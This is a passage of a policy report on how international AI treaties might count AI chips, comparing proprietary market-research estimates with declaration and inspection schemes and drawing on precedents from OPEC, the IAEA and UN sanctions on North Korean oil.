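IDC makes an exception for lawsuits. A party that has bought the data can use it in court if the party signs an agreement with IDC and the court restricts who sees the data, through a protective order or a confidentiality ring (a named group of people who may read the documents). A treaty body could try to negotiate something similar for disputes between states. The accused state's representatives would then see the figure, but not how IDC arrived at it.

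IDC's rules also make it hard for clients to publish evidence about its accuracy. A client who quotes a forecast or tracker must use the latest edition, and IDC warns that it will probably refuse permission for calculations based on its data. Anyone publishing the error in an old IDC forecast would have to quote a superseded edition and do a calculation. The rules probably exist to stop vendors from advertising with old or selective numbers, but they also apply to researchers.

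### The separation of IDC and Hyperion Research

Governments can have their own reasons for restricting a research firm's records. In January 2017, China Oceanwide Holdings and IDG Capital agreed to buy International Data Group, IDC's parent company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign takeovers, approved the sale but excluded IDC's high-performance computing group, whose analysts tracked the supercomputer market.

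In AIwire's *IDC’s HPC Group Spun out to Temporary Trusteeship* (2017), the group's head, Earl Joseph, says IDC had to remove 20 years of the group's documents from its records, in "three rounds of purges", and stay out of the high-performance computing business for three years. A trustee took over the group, renamed Hyperion Research, while looking for an American owner. insideHPC's *Hyperion Research Becomes Independent Company* (2017) reports that Joseph bought it himself in December.

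About 60% of the group's work was for the US government, and the committee reportedly objected because that research was sensitive. It let the buyers have the rest of IDC, including its research on the wider server market. The case shows that a government may intervene when a firm's records reveal the government's own plans or needs, but not that officials would object to foreign ownership of a table of worldwide shipments. A table of who owns AI chips, and where, might worry them more, especially if it covered government buyers.

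Ownership can also change during a treaty's lifetime. Four years after the sale, Oceanwide needed money to repay debt and agreed to sell IDC's parent to the American private equity company Blackstone for $1.3 billion, according to *Blackstone to Buy Tech Research Firm IDG From China’s Oceanwide* (Liao, 2021). If a treaty body relied on one firm's data, some of its members might find the firm's new owner unacceptable.

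### What has to stay secret

Secrecy probably produces better information in some cases. Sources who trust an analyst to protect them will say more, and subscriptions pay for work that few others fund. Even Epoch AI's open estimates rely partly on SemiAnalysis's figures. If research firms had to name their sources, everyone might have worse numbers. It is hard to say how much worse, because nobody outside the firms knows how much they depend on confidential contacts.

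The main argument for publishing methods is that other people can find mistakes. Readers could trace much of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's Trainium2 estimate to two assumptions, but they can't trace the disagreement between SemiAnalysis's and Omdia's estimates of Amazon's older chips to its source.

SemiAnalysis's customers include hyperscalers, which can privately check estimates of their own chips because they know exactly how many they own. But a hyperscaler that found an error might prefer to leave its competitors misinformed. Investors and governments have more reason to complain about errors but rarely know the true number.

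Firms could disclose much of what would help outsiders with little risk to their sources, and definitions are the clearest example. DIGITIMES publishes its definition of a high-end AI server without putting any supplier's employee at risk. IDC would lose some sales if it gave away its guides to definitions and methods, but its main products are the data.

A firm can also describe what its estimates probably miss. SemiAnalysis says its model of Chinese data centres undercounts projects below 30 megawatts, sites that government bodies and companies build for themselves, and very early announcements. A firm that estimates AI chip numbers could similarly state whether its count includes gaming cards, smuggled chips and unsold stock.

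Firms could publish error ranges to show how confident their analysts are without revealing whom they spoke to. An unusually narrow range might suggest that a firm had an inside source for a particular chip, but the firm could avoid this by rounding or giving one range for a group of chips.

Past revisions are slightly more sensitive commercially, because SemiAnalysis sells historical data along with its forecasts, but a competitor would gain little from a two-year-old forecast. SemiAnalysis has already published the size of some of its data centre revisions, when they were small. Publishing all of them would probably embarrass the company more than it would hurt it commercially, and embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy if governments are going to rely on the figures.

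Outsiders need inputs such as yields, contract prices and packaging allocations to test an estimate, but the exact numbers could identify a source. A firm could instead publish the type of evidence behind each input, such as a company filing, a customs record or an interview. A treaty body could then see when two firms had relied on the same public filings. It still could not tell whether two anonymous interviews were with the same person, unless someone both firms trusted compared their lists of sources.

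## How accurate an estimate a treaty would need

Whether secret estimation methods are a problem for a treaty depends partly on how accurate the treaty's figures have to be. An estimate that is off by 10% is good enough for planning, but an error of that size could hide several of the world's largest data centres. The leading proposals for AI treaties count chips through declarations, sales records and inspections instead of relying on such estimates.

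### How the proposals would count chips

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop companies and governments from building AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring. Any group of chips in one place or on one network that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary eight-GPU servers.

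Each member state would have 120 days to give the treaty body a register of these clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty body certified its destruction, so nobody would have to guess how many chips had left service. Inspectors would monitor production, starting with the processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, and follow every new chip until it was installed.

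Chips made before the treaty are harder to count. Scher and colleagues would have governments collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers and compare them with the declarations. International inspectors might see only samples of these records. Satellite images, electricity data, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help find chips missing from the records. In their draft, Scher and colleagues mention open-source intelligence in general but give market research firms no task.

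*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets a much higher threshold. It covers only clusters with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips. Owners would declare these clusters and what they ran on them. A register of individual chips would make checking easier, but Baker and colleagues do not consider it strictly necessary. Their six layers of verification are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Published chip estimates would fall under "open-source information", which they mention only as one of several less robust supplements.

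*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, leaves the most room for outside estimates. Harack, Trager and colleagues write that states can learn the "broad shape" of each other's activities, including investment in computing, without the other side's cooperation. A chip estimate could contribute to that, although their examples are satellite imagery and intelligence operations. To check what data centres compute, they would rely on special hardware installed inside them. They think this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

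The first count matters a great deal in any of these schemes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then monitoring them. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. But inspectors would have no record for tracking a chip they missed at the start.

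### The size of the stock

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six.

The total had probably doubled by the summer of 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd large sites in an Epoch AI dataset represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, though the figure is rough because some of the sites were still under construction. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would have raised the total from 20 million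 to about 40 million by the end of July. Both figures come from Epoch AI, so their agreement shows only that its datasets are consistent with each other.

A 10% error is therefore 2 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 and 4.4 million for July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, one of the largest in the world, had about 500,000 at the end of 2025, so these errors equal about four and nearly nine such campuses. An error of 4.4 million is also enough for 275,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, the size MIRI uses as its threshold.

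At Emberson's growth rate, the stock grows by about 10% a month. An estimate and a set of declarations dated one month apart would differ by about 4 million H100-equivalents even if both were exactly right. A 90-day-old register would leave out about a quarter of the chips in existence. A treaty that slowed production would reduce this problem, but it would still have to set a single counting date and specify whether a chip counts from its sale, its delivery or its first use.

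### Setting a baseline

A treaty body could use estimates in four ways, and the first, setting a baseline, needs the least accuracy. Before a treaty takes effect, governments have to decide how many inspectors to hire and how large a cluster they can afford to monitor. Those decisions would change little whether the July stock was 35 million or 55 million H100-equivalents. A baseline would also show whether the first declarations were plausible, since a declared world total of 15 million would clearly omit some chips.

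Errors matter more if the treaty uses the baseline to set a limit. MIRI's draft would allow the treaty's governing council to cap yearly chip production. Suppose the council set the cap at 10% of the existing stock, which it estimated at 50 million H100-equivalents. If the true stock was 40 million, manufacturers could make 5 million a year instead of 4 million. Basing the cap on inspected chips would avoid this.

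### Checking a declaration

To check declarations against an estimate, the treaty body would calculate a balance:

unexplained chips = estimated chips made − certified retirements − declared chips

The result would rarely be zero, even if every state was honest, because the estimate has some error. If the error has a standard deviation of 10%, the estimate is within 10% of the truth about two times in three. On a stock of 44 million H100-equivalents, 10% is 4.4 million.

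The treaty body would want to avoid accusing honest states. If it accepts a false alarm one time in 20, it can raise the alarm only when the gap is larger than 1.645 standard deviations, or about 7.2 million. It would also want to catch real violations, say 19 times out of 20. For that, the hidden stock has to be larger than the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations:

smallest stock it can reliably detect ≈ 3.3 × standard deviation of the error

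With a 10% error, this is about 14.5 million H100-equivalents, or a third of the world's AI computing power. A state that hid the equivalent of twenty Project Rainiers would probably, but not certainly, be caught. The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that the declared chips exist.

The same formula gives the accuracy that the treaty body would need to detect smaller stocks:

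| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Share of 44 million | Largest error that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre after its planned expansion | 1.4 million | 3.2% | 1% |
| Project Rainier in Indiana | 500,000 | 1.1% | 0.35% |
| Smallest data centre that intelligence agencies could probably find | 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| A small hidden cluster | 1,000 | 0.002% | 0.0007% |
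| MIRI's threshold | 16 | 0.00004% | 0.00001% |

The 10,000 figure is Scher and colleagues' own judgement. They also calculate that 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which their ban begins, in about 12 days. The smaller rows in the table would therefore matter under their treaty. No market estimate is anywhere near accurate enough for those rows, since the few that outsiders can check against real figures were off by about 2% to 79%.

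Nuclear inspectors face the same limit. At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, they add deliveries to the opening stock and compare the result with shipments plus the closing stock. Measurements are never perfect, so a gap appears even when nobody has taken anything. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and the error in the balance is 1%, or 80 kilograms, inspectors can reliably detect only losses above about 260 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Baker and colleagues similarly say that AI verification often relies on sampling and approximation, which may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

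Unlike powder, chips are separate items, and inspectors could count them one by one, as they can count fuel assemblies at an ordinary nuclear reactor. If a sales record lists 64 chips that no state has declared, an inspector can ask the buyer where they are, however many millions of other chips exist. An estimate of the total doesn't identify individual chips to trace, so a threshold of 16 could make sense for a register even though it is hopeless for an estimate. That threshold would still be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find, and they allow two years to register the smallest ones.

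Monitoring new production would not remove the error in the first count. Suppose the treaty body starts with an estimate that could be wrong by 4.4 million chips and then counts every new chip perfectly until the stock has tripled. The possible error falls from 10% of the total to about 3%, but it is still 4.4 million chips. It shrinks only as the old chips wear out or stop being useful.

A separate balance for each country would be more sensitive if the estimates were equally accurate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. That share of 44 million is 4.4 million. With a 10% error, or 440,000, the treaty body could reliably detect a hidden stock of about 1.45 million.

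In practice, estimates for countries are less accurate because chips cross borders unrecorded. Scher and colleagues put the number of H100s smuggled into China at 100,000 to 1 million, without citing a source. The gap between those figures is about twice the 440,000. Estimates for single users can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI writes that Google DeepMind could have had from around 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a difference as large as three Project Rainiers.

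### Choosing where to inspect

To choose a site for inspection, the treaty body needs to know who has undeclared chips and where they might be. An estimate of the total number of chips in the world doesn't include that information, even if it is accurate to 1%.

Wrong leads would use up scarce inspections. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites) a year in each country. In a country with many undeclared sites, inspectors would find about five a year if one lead in four were correct, but only one every five years if one in a hundred were.

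The largest sites are the easiest to locate, but most of the computing power is elsewhere. Based on the figures Liang reports, sites outside Epoch AI's list hold about 32 million H100-equivalents, which would fill 3,200 data centres of 10,000 each. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will learn to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. A violator could then spread its chips among small data centres, and inspectors would have to check those too.

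The research firms' detailed tables could be much more useful than their totals for finding undeclared chips. Suppose a table shows that a company bought 50,000 chips, and the company has declared none. That lead would be worth following even if the true number was 35,000, but worthless if the chips had gone to another company with a similar name or the buyer had resold them. So the quantities can be far off, but the names and places must mostly be right. SemiAnalysis's data centre model may be the best commercial source of such leads, because it covers specific buildings.

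### Proving a breach

An estimate alone could hardly prove that a state had broken a treaty. The accused state could reply that the missing chips were in transit, in a warehouse or in another country, or that the analysts had assumed too low a price. Such explanations are often true. Nvidia's 700,000 or so unsold H200s at the end of 2025 would more than account for a gap the size of Project Rainier.

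Under MIRI's draft, even starting an inspection could require strong evidence. A challenge inspection needs "credible information" and the agreement of every member of the governing council. The council's only members would at first be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. An estimate would be easy to dismiss if neither government could see how it was made.

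Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, order a temporary shutdown of some clusters or impose partial penalties. A market estimate could reasonably justify asking for clarification, and perhaps investigating further if other evidence supported the estimate. To prove a breach, inspectors would need specific evidence, such as a building containing undeclared chips whose serial numbers match a sales record.

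### Why averaging the firms may not help

A treaty body could buy estimates from several firms and average them. This works well if the firms make unrelated mistakes, because some will be too high when others are too low. It works much less well if they make the same mistakes. For *n* estimates whose errors all have the same standard deviation σ:

variance of the mean = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*

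Here ρ is the correlation between any two firms' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If each firm has an error of 15%, the error of the average is:

| Correlation | Four firms | Ten firms | Unlimited firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | 13.2% | 12.8% | 12.5% |
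| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

At a correlation of 0.7, buying three more estimates reduces the error only from 15% to about 13%, and buying more could never bring it below 12.5%.

Correlation also makes the firms look more accurate than they are. If four firms' estimates had 15% errors with a correlation of 0.7, they would typically differ from each other only as much as independent estimates with errors of about 8%. An official who knew only the four figures might divide 8% by two, the square root of four, and conclude that the average was accurate to about 4%, when the true error would be three times as large.

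The 0.7 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real correlation. Calculating it would take many dated estimates from each firm and the true figures to compare them with. But one widely quoted number illustrates how estimates come to share errors.

In January 2026, The Decoder published *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI had compiled this world total from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and media reports, including Nvidia prices from SemiAnalysis and HSBC. For Amazon's chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* cites Omdia's count of chips deployed in 2024, SemiAnalysis's estimates of how fast Trainium production grew, and evidence from data centres.

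The 15 million total included Epoch AI's overcount of Trainium2s, so everyone who repeated the total repeated that error. Others also repeated Epoch AI's later figures. The New York Times used some of them, according to Chip Briefing, and DIGITIMES, which sells its own estimates, published Liang's article on Epoch AI's data centres.

An official who collected figures from The Decoder, the New York Times, DIGITIMES's news pages and SemiAnalysis could mistake them for four independent sources. Two of them report Epoch AI's work, and the other two rely on some of the same evidence.

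Averaging also requires that the firms estimate the same quantity. If TrendForce and MIC define an AI server differently, the average of their totals does not estimate the server count under either definition.

A less accurate second source can be more valuable than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of the first source's. Suppose the treaty body has one estimate with a 15% error. Adding another with a 15% error reduces the combined error to 13.8% if the two estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.7. Adding an independent estimate with a 20% error instead, and giving it less weight, reduces the combined error to 12%. The independent estimate might be based on electricity use, for example, as long as its author had not adjusted it to match the chip firms' totals.

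### A US export limit based on chip counts

The United States already has a legal limit that depends on a count of AI chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed its rules for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The bureau used to presume that it would deny such exports, but it now considers each application individually if the exporter meets certain conditions.

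One condition caps the total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the model went on sale. Because both totals count the same model, the cap allows at most one chip for China and Macau for every two for the United States.

The company applying for the licence must tell the government how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. An independent laboratory must test the chips before export, but only to confirm their performance, and it may test just a sample. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certification by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not require anyone to audit the shipment count independently or publish it, and it does not mention market research.

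Even Nvidia may not know the exact number, since it has to estimate where the chips it sells through server manufacturers end up. An exporter also has a reason to count doubtful cases as American, since every two chips added to the American count allow one more sale to China.

Outsiders had to estimate the cap. The think tank CNAS (2026) put it at almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, gives about 890,000, based on American sales of "a little under two million" H200s and AMD MI325Xs in the previous year. The two figures may be close only because both used the same calculation. The real cap could be higher, because the rule counts all sales since each model's launch rather than one year's.

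A 10% error in the American count behind the 890,000 cap would move the cap by 89,000 chips, nearly the whole allowance of a large Chinese buyer. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

CNAS considers the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Faster approvals would leave less time to check an exporter's count, but the report does not show that staff skipped such checks.

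The cap made little difference at first because Nvidia shipped so few chips. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The same week, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had obtained licences. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August.

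The rule appears to still be in force as of early December 2026. If the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong count as exports to China, they have used about two-thirds of an 890,000-chip cap, leaving room for 290,000 more. A 10% error in the American count would then change the cap by almost a third of that remaining room.

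## How other agreements use figures they cannot inspect

The American cap on H200 exports depends on sales figures that outsiders cannot check. Agreements on oil production, nuclear material and sanctions have had the same problem for decades. Outside estimates have helped their administrators track what members do and decide what to ask about, but have not been enough to prove a violation when a powerful state disputed them.

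### OPEC's secondary sources

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and partners such as Russia, together known as OPEC+, set limits on how much oil members produce. *OPEC Oil Production Data* (Mollet and Al Muhanna, 2018) explains that a country may overstate its output to claim a larger quota, or understate it to hide production above its limit. OPEC therefore judges output by averaging estimates from outside organisations, which it calls secondary sources.

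In 2018 there were six: the price reporting agencies Platts and Argus, the news agency Energy Intelligence, the consultancy IHS Markit, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body made up mainly of oil importers. They all used much the same method:

production = exports + domestic use + increase in stocks

Tankers carry almost all of OPEC's exports, so analysts can estimate them by counting ships. Domestic use and stocks are harder to estimate. Saudi Arabia, for example, burns 300,000 to 650,000 barrels a day in its power stations, depending on the season. Analysts fill the gaps with help from confidential contacts in oil ministries and national oil companies, so outsiders cannot verify the results. Only Platts and Argus had published descriptions of their methods.

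In 2016 the sources' estimates of OPEC's total output differed by up to 1.5 million barrels a day, or roughly 5%. Mollet and Al Muhanna found no difference in method large enough to explain this gap. Definitions can add to it, as they do for AI servers. OPEC does not count condensate, a very light oil. The IEA classed the output of two large Nigerian fields as condensate, while Energy Intelligence counted it as crude. Many of the sources consult each other before they publish, creating what Mollet and Al Muhanna call "something of an echo chamber", so the true uncertainty may be larger than 5%.

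Small differences matter when OPEC+ compares output with targets. BOE Report, an energy news site, listed Kazakhstan as 144,000 barrels a day above its target and Russia as 101,000 below. If OPEC averaged seven estimates and replaced one source with another whose estimate for Kazakhstan was 350,000 barrels a day lower, the average would fall by 50,000. That would remove about a third of Kazakhstan's excess even if its production hadn't changed.

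OPEC's members choose the sources, and they have changed the list twice in recent years. On 31 March 2022 their ministers voted to drop the IEA and add the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. One OPEC+ source told Argus Media that the IEA had "compromised their technical analysis to fit their narrative", and pointed out that it often revised its estimates and that they differed from the others. Another objected to the IEA's political position. The agency had been pressing OPEC+ to produce more oil and bring down prices.

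Removing an unusual estimate makes the remaining sources agree more closely, but it makes the average more accurate only if that estimate was worse than the others. The new list was also less varied than it looked, because one owner supplied two of the seven estimates. S&P Global Commodity Insights, the successor to Platts, reported that it and IHS Markit now belonged to the same company. According to MEES, a Middle East energy newsletter, the IEA responded by publishing its monthly OPEC+ production figures.

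On 3 February 2025 the ministers replaced the EIA and Rystad with three private firms, Kpler, OilX and ESAI, which left no government agency on the list. MEES reports that the decision was unanimous. In a statement quoted by BOE Report, the ministers cited "thorough analysis from the OPEC Secretariat", and one OPEC+ source said the EIA was removed because of gaps in what it provided. There is no public evidence that President Trump's call for OPEC to lower prices, made shortly before, influenced the decision.

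Members have argued more about capacity than about monthly output, because capacity affects their future limits. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had asked for. To set limits for 2027, OPEC+ planned to have outsiders assess members' capacity between January and September 2026. Argus Media reports that a firm from outside the United States would assess Russia and Venezuela. For Iran, OPEC+ would use the secondary sources' average for August, September and October 2026. A country that knows which three months will count has a reason to raise its actual or apparent output as much as it can during them.

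An AI treaty body could easily average estimates from several sources, as OPEC does, but its members would find it harder to agree on which sources to use. OPEC's members want broadly the same thing from the estimates, a credible limit on supply, and can replace a source that most of them distrust. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side might reject the sources the other trusted.

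### Outside information in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether declared or not. Inspectors could never find undeclared material by looking only at declared material, so the IAEA treats the use of outside information as part of its existing rights and duties under these agreements. Its Statute also asks members to share information they think would help.

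This practice dates mainly from 1991, when the agency used all the information it had to check Iraq's declarations. That year it set up a unit to analyse open sources. It also told its governing board that it used public information and material states had collected "through national means", which includes intelligence.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) sorts the agency's information into three types: what the state provides, what the agency's own inspections and analysis produce, and everything else. Reports from states and the agency's inspections supply the great majority of this information. The agency receives about 700,000 entries a year in accounting reports alone.

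The rest includes scientific papers, patents, trade statistics, company websites and satellite images from about 20 commercial providers. The IAEA also subscribes to commercial databases and reads trade publications such as *Nucleonics Week*. A treaty body that bought SemiAnalysis's workbook would therefore be following a practice nuclear inspectors already use.

Third parties also give the IAEA information about states, for example about attempts to buy nuclear equipment. The agency says this is a very small part of the information it uses, and that some of it was not credible. Before the agency acts on it, specialists consider whether the source is reliable, the technical content makes sense and the information matters for safeguards. They also compare it with the state's declarations and the agency's other records. For instance, they can check a state's declared depleted uranium against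 a directory of radiotherapy centres, whose equipment may contain it as shielding.

If the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it always begins by asking the state concerned, and it may then inspect a site. The outside information prompts the question, but any finding against the state rests on its answer and on what inspectors see. In 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu complained that the IAEA had done nothing with Israeli evidence about Iran. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, replied that it takes no information at face value, according to the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs.

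Russia has objected to this practice since at least 2012. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American think tank, Russian officials asked at board meetings whether third-party information would bias inspections. The Russian ambassador Berdennikov (2014) made the fullest version of the objection in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He complained that no mechanism guaranteed that the information was authentic, and that states had to trust the agency's staff. He also argued that governments could plant false allegations to put pressure on a rival, or use the agency to check their own intelligence.

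Berdennikov therefore wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information that did not come from its own inspections, and to defend that information in open debate at the board. The accused state would have the right to reply publicly. Brazil made a narrower request, proposing that the agency act strictly within each state's safeguards agreement (IAEA committee record, 2014).

The worry about forgeries is reasonable, since the IAEA has received information that was not credible. But a rule requiring the origin of all information to be public would silence most confidential sources. Research firms could not meet it, because they do not name their contacts. Yet their estimates are open to the abuse that Berdennikov feared, since a government could feed an analyst a false figure.

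If a treaty body used a firm's figures only to ask questions, a state would have to explain a false figure but would not be found in violation because of it. However, a state that had to answer dozens of poorly supported questions might reveal a good deal about its companies, so the treaty would need to set a minimum standard of evidence for asking one.

### North Korea's oil imports

The United Nations tried to enforce a numerical limit partly through estimates. In resolution 2397 of December 2017, the Security Council capped supplies of refined petroleum to North Korea at 500,000 barrels a year. Suppliers had to report their deliveries to the Council's sanctions committee every 30 days. Once the reported total reached 95% of the cap, the committee's staff would tell all states to stop deliveries for the rest of the year.

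North Korea also obtained fuel from ships that met its tankers at sea, and nobody reported those deliveries. Governments estimated them from satellite images of tankers in North Korean ports:

fuel delivered = sum over port calls of (tanker's capacity × share of the capacity filled)

An image can show a ship, and a register may list its capacity, but neither shows how full the ship was. In 2018 the United States told the committee that tankers had made at least 148 illegal deliveries by 18 August. It gave three scenarios for the amount delivered, all far above the cap. One of its tables assumed the tankers were only 33% full.

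The number of deliveries was strong evidence by itself. If all 148 took place, they needed to average only about 3,400 barrels each to reach the cap. The UN Panel of Experts, which investigated violations for the committee, documented a single transfer at sea of 57,623 barrels. Russia replied that the American information was "fragmentary" and that results from "computer modelling" were insufficient. The panel concluded in its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) that it lacked "definitive evidence" of a breach.

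The committee decided everything by consensus, so any member could block a finding. The South China Morning Post reports that in July 2018 Russia and China blocked an American request to declare a breach, and that they did so again the following year, when 25 other countries supported the United States. Russia and China were also North Korea's main suppliers of petroleum products.

In July 2020, 43 states tried again, listing 56 illicit shipments from the first five months of the year and submitting images for 20 of them. They estimated that these shipments and the declared deliveries totaled 600,000 to 1.6 million barrels. Even the low estimate was above the cap. The Taipei Times reports that the UN panel now agreed that deliveries had "far exceeded" the cap, and that China and Russia dismissed this as "based on assumptions and estimations".

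*Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council* (Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, 2020) describes how Russia and China reported their deliveries in tons, although the cap was in barrels. The resolution gave a conversion rate for crude oil but none for refined products. A ton of fuel oil is about 6.4 barrels and a ton of petrol about 8.4. The two countries also argued that nobody could convert their figures until the committee agreed on a rate, and for years they did not agree to one.

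The two countries' declared deliveries stayed below the cap whichever conversion rate was used. In 2019 they declared 56,207 tons, which is between 360,000 and 472,000 barrels. Even the higher figure is just below the 475,000 barrels that would have stopped deliveries. But without a rate, the committee had no official total to add the estimated deliveries to. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña conclude that the two countries used the dispute to prevent a halt. According to NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate that can help squeeze North Korean nuke*, the committee announced rates after four years and converted the old reports. The rate for unspecified products is 7.98 barrels per ton.

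The agreed rate did not settle the argument, because the undeclared deliveries were still estimated. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2023) includes one state's estimate that 46 deliveries had brought in about 781,497 barrels by 1 May. That figure seems to assume that the tankers were 90% full. If they were 60% full, the total would be about 521,000 barrels, which is still above the cap. The total would fall under the cap only if the tankers were less than about 58% full.

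Two of the panel's experts objected that these figures were estimates and that the panel could not separate legal deliveries from illegal ones. The second point matters for deciding which ships broke the rules, but much less for the cap, which covered legal and illegal deliveries together. The declared and estimated totals never came close to each other:

| Period | Declared deliveries, barrels | Outside estimate, barrels |
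|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 331,000 | more than 500,000 by mid-August |
| January–May 2020 | at most 138,000 | 600,000 to 1.6 million |
| January–April 2023 | 158,000 | 781,000 |
| 2024 | less than 300,000 | more than 1 million, March–October |

The declared figures for 2018 and 2020 use the rate of 7.98, and the 2020 figure covers deliveries up to the end of August. The 2024 figures come from Lloyd's List, a shipping publication. The gap for all of 2023 was probably wider than in the table. NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) reports that 55 states estimated deliveries of up to 1.5 million barrels by mid-September 2023, and that China and Russia again disputed the estimate.

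The estimates did not stop deliveries under the cap, but the committee did act against individual ships. In March 2018 it put 27 vessels and 21 companies and other entities on its sanctions list, mainly for transferring petroleum at sea. Such transfers to North Korean ships were illegal whether or not North Korea had reached the cap. Russia and China did not block those listings, so they accepted evidence about individual ships even though they rejected an estimate of total deliveries that year.

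*Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), recounts that Russia ended the panel in March 2024 by vetoing its renewal, after the panel had begun to investigate arms transfers between North Korea and Russia. Eleven states then formed the MSMT to continue the work. The team can publish evidence without Russia's consent, but it has no power to order a halt. It also found that Russia had supplied refined oil without the required reports.

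An AI treaty could avoid such a dispute by specifying its units, conversion rates and counting date in its text. It could also set default assumptions for missing data, as the UN might have done for the load of a tanker. Vetoes are harder to avoid, and MIRI's draft treaty includes one over inspections.

### Published methods and outside audits

Financial regulators have faced a problem with oil prices much like the one with chip estimates. Price reporting agencies such as Platts and Argus assess the price of oil from deals, bids and offers that traders report voluntarily. Many contracts use the assessed price to determine who pays whom. In 2011 G20 leaders asked for better oversight, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together financial regulators, responded with its *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* (2012).

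IOSCO was concerned that a trader could report only the deals that helped its position, or press an assessor to use judgement in its favour. It pointed to recent settlements over LIBOR, an interest rate that banks had manipulated by submitting false figures. The principles ask an agency to:

- publish its method, including the rules for using judgement and leaving data out
- announce changes in advance and let users comment
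- supervise its assessors and protect them from conflicts of interest
- keep the data and reasoning behind each assessment for five years
- have an outside auditor review whether it follows its method and the principles

Agencies adopt the principles voluntarily, but IOSCO recommended that regulators consider banning financial contracts based on prices from agencies that have not adopted them. IOSCO avoided stricter rules partly because traders are free to stop reporting, and some might have done so if the agencies had required them to report every deal.

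IOSCO concluded in 2014 that the agencies had made good progress, and outside reviews confirmed that their policies were consistent with the principles. But in *Oil price reporting agencies' principles won't deter manipulation, say critics*, the consultant Liz Bossley argues that the industry is too important to leave unregulated.

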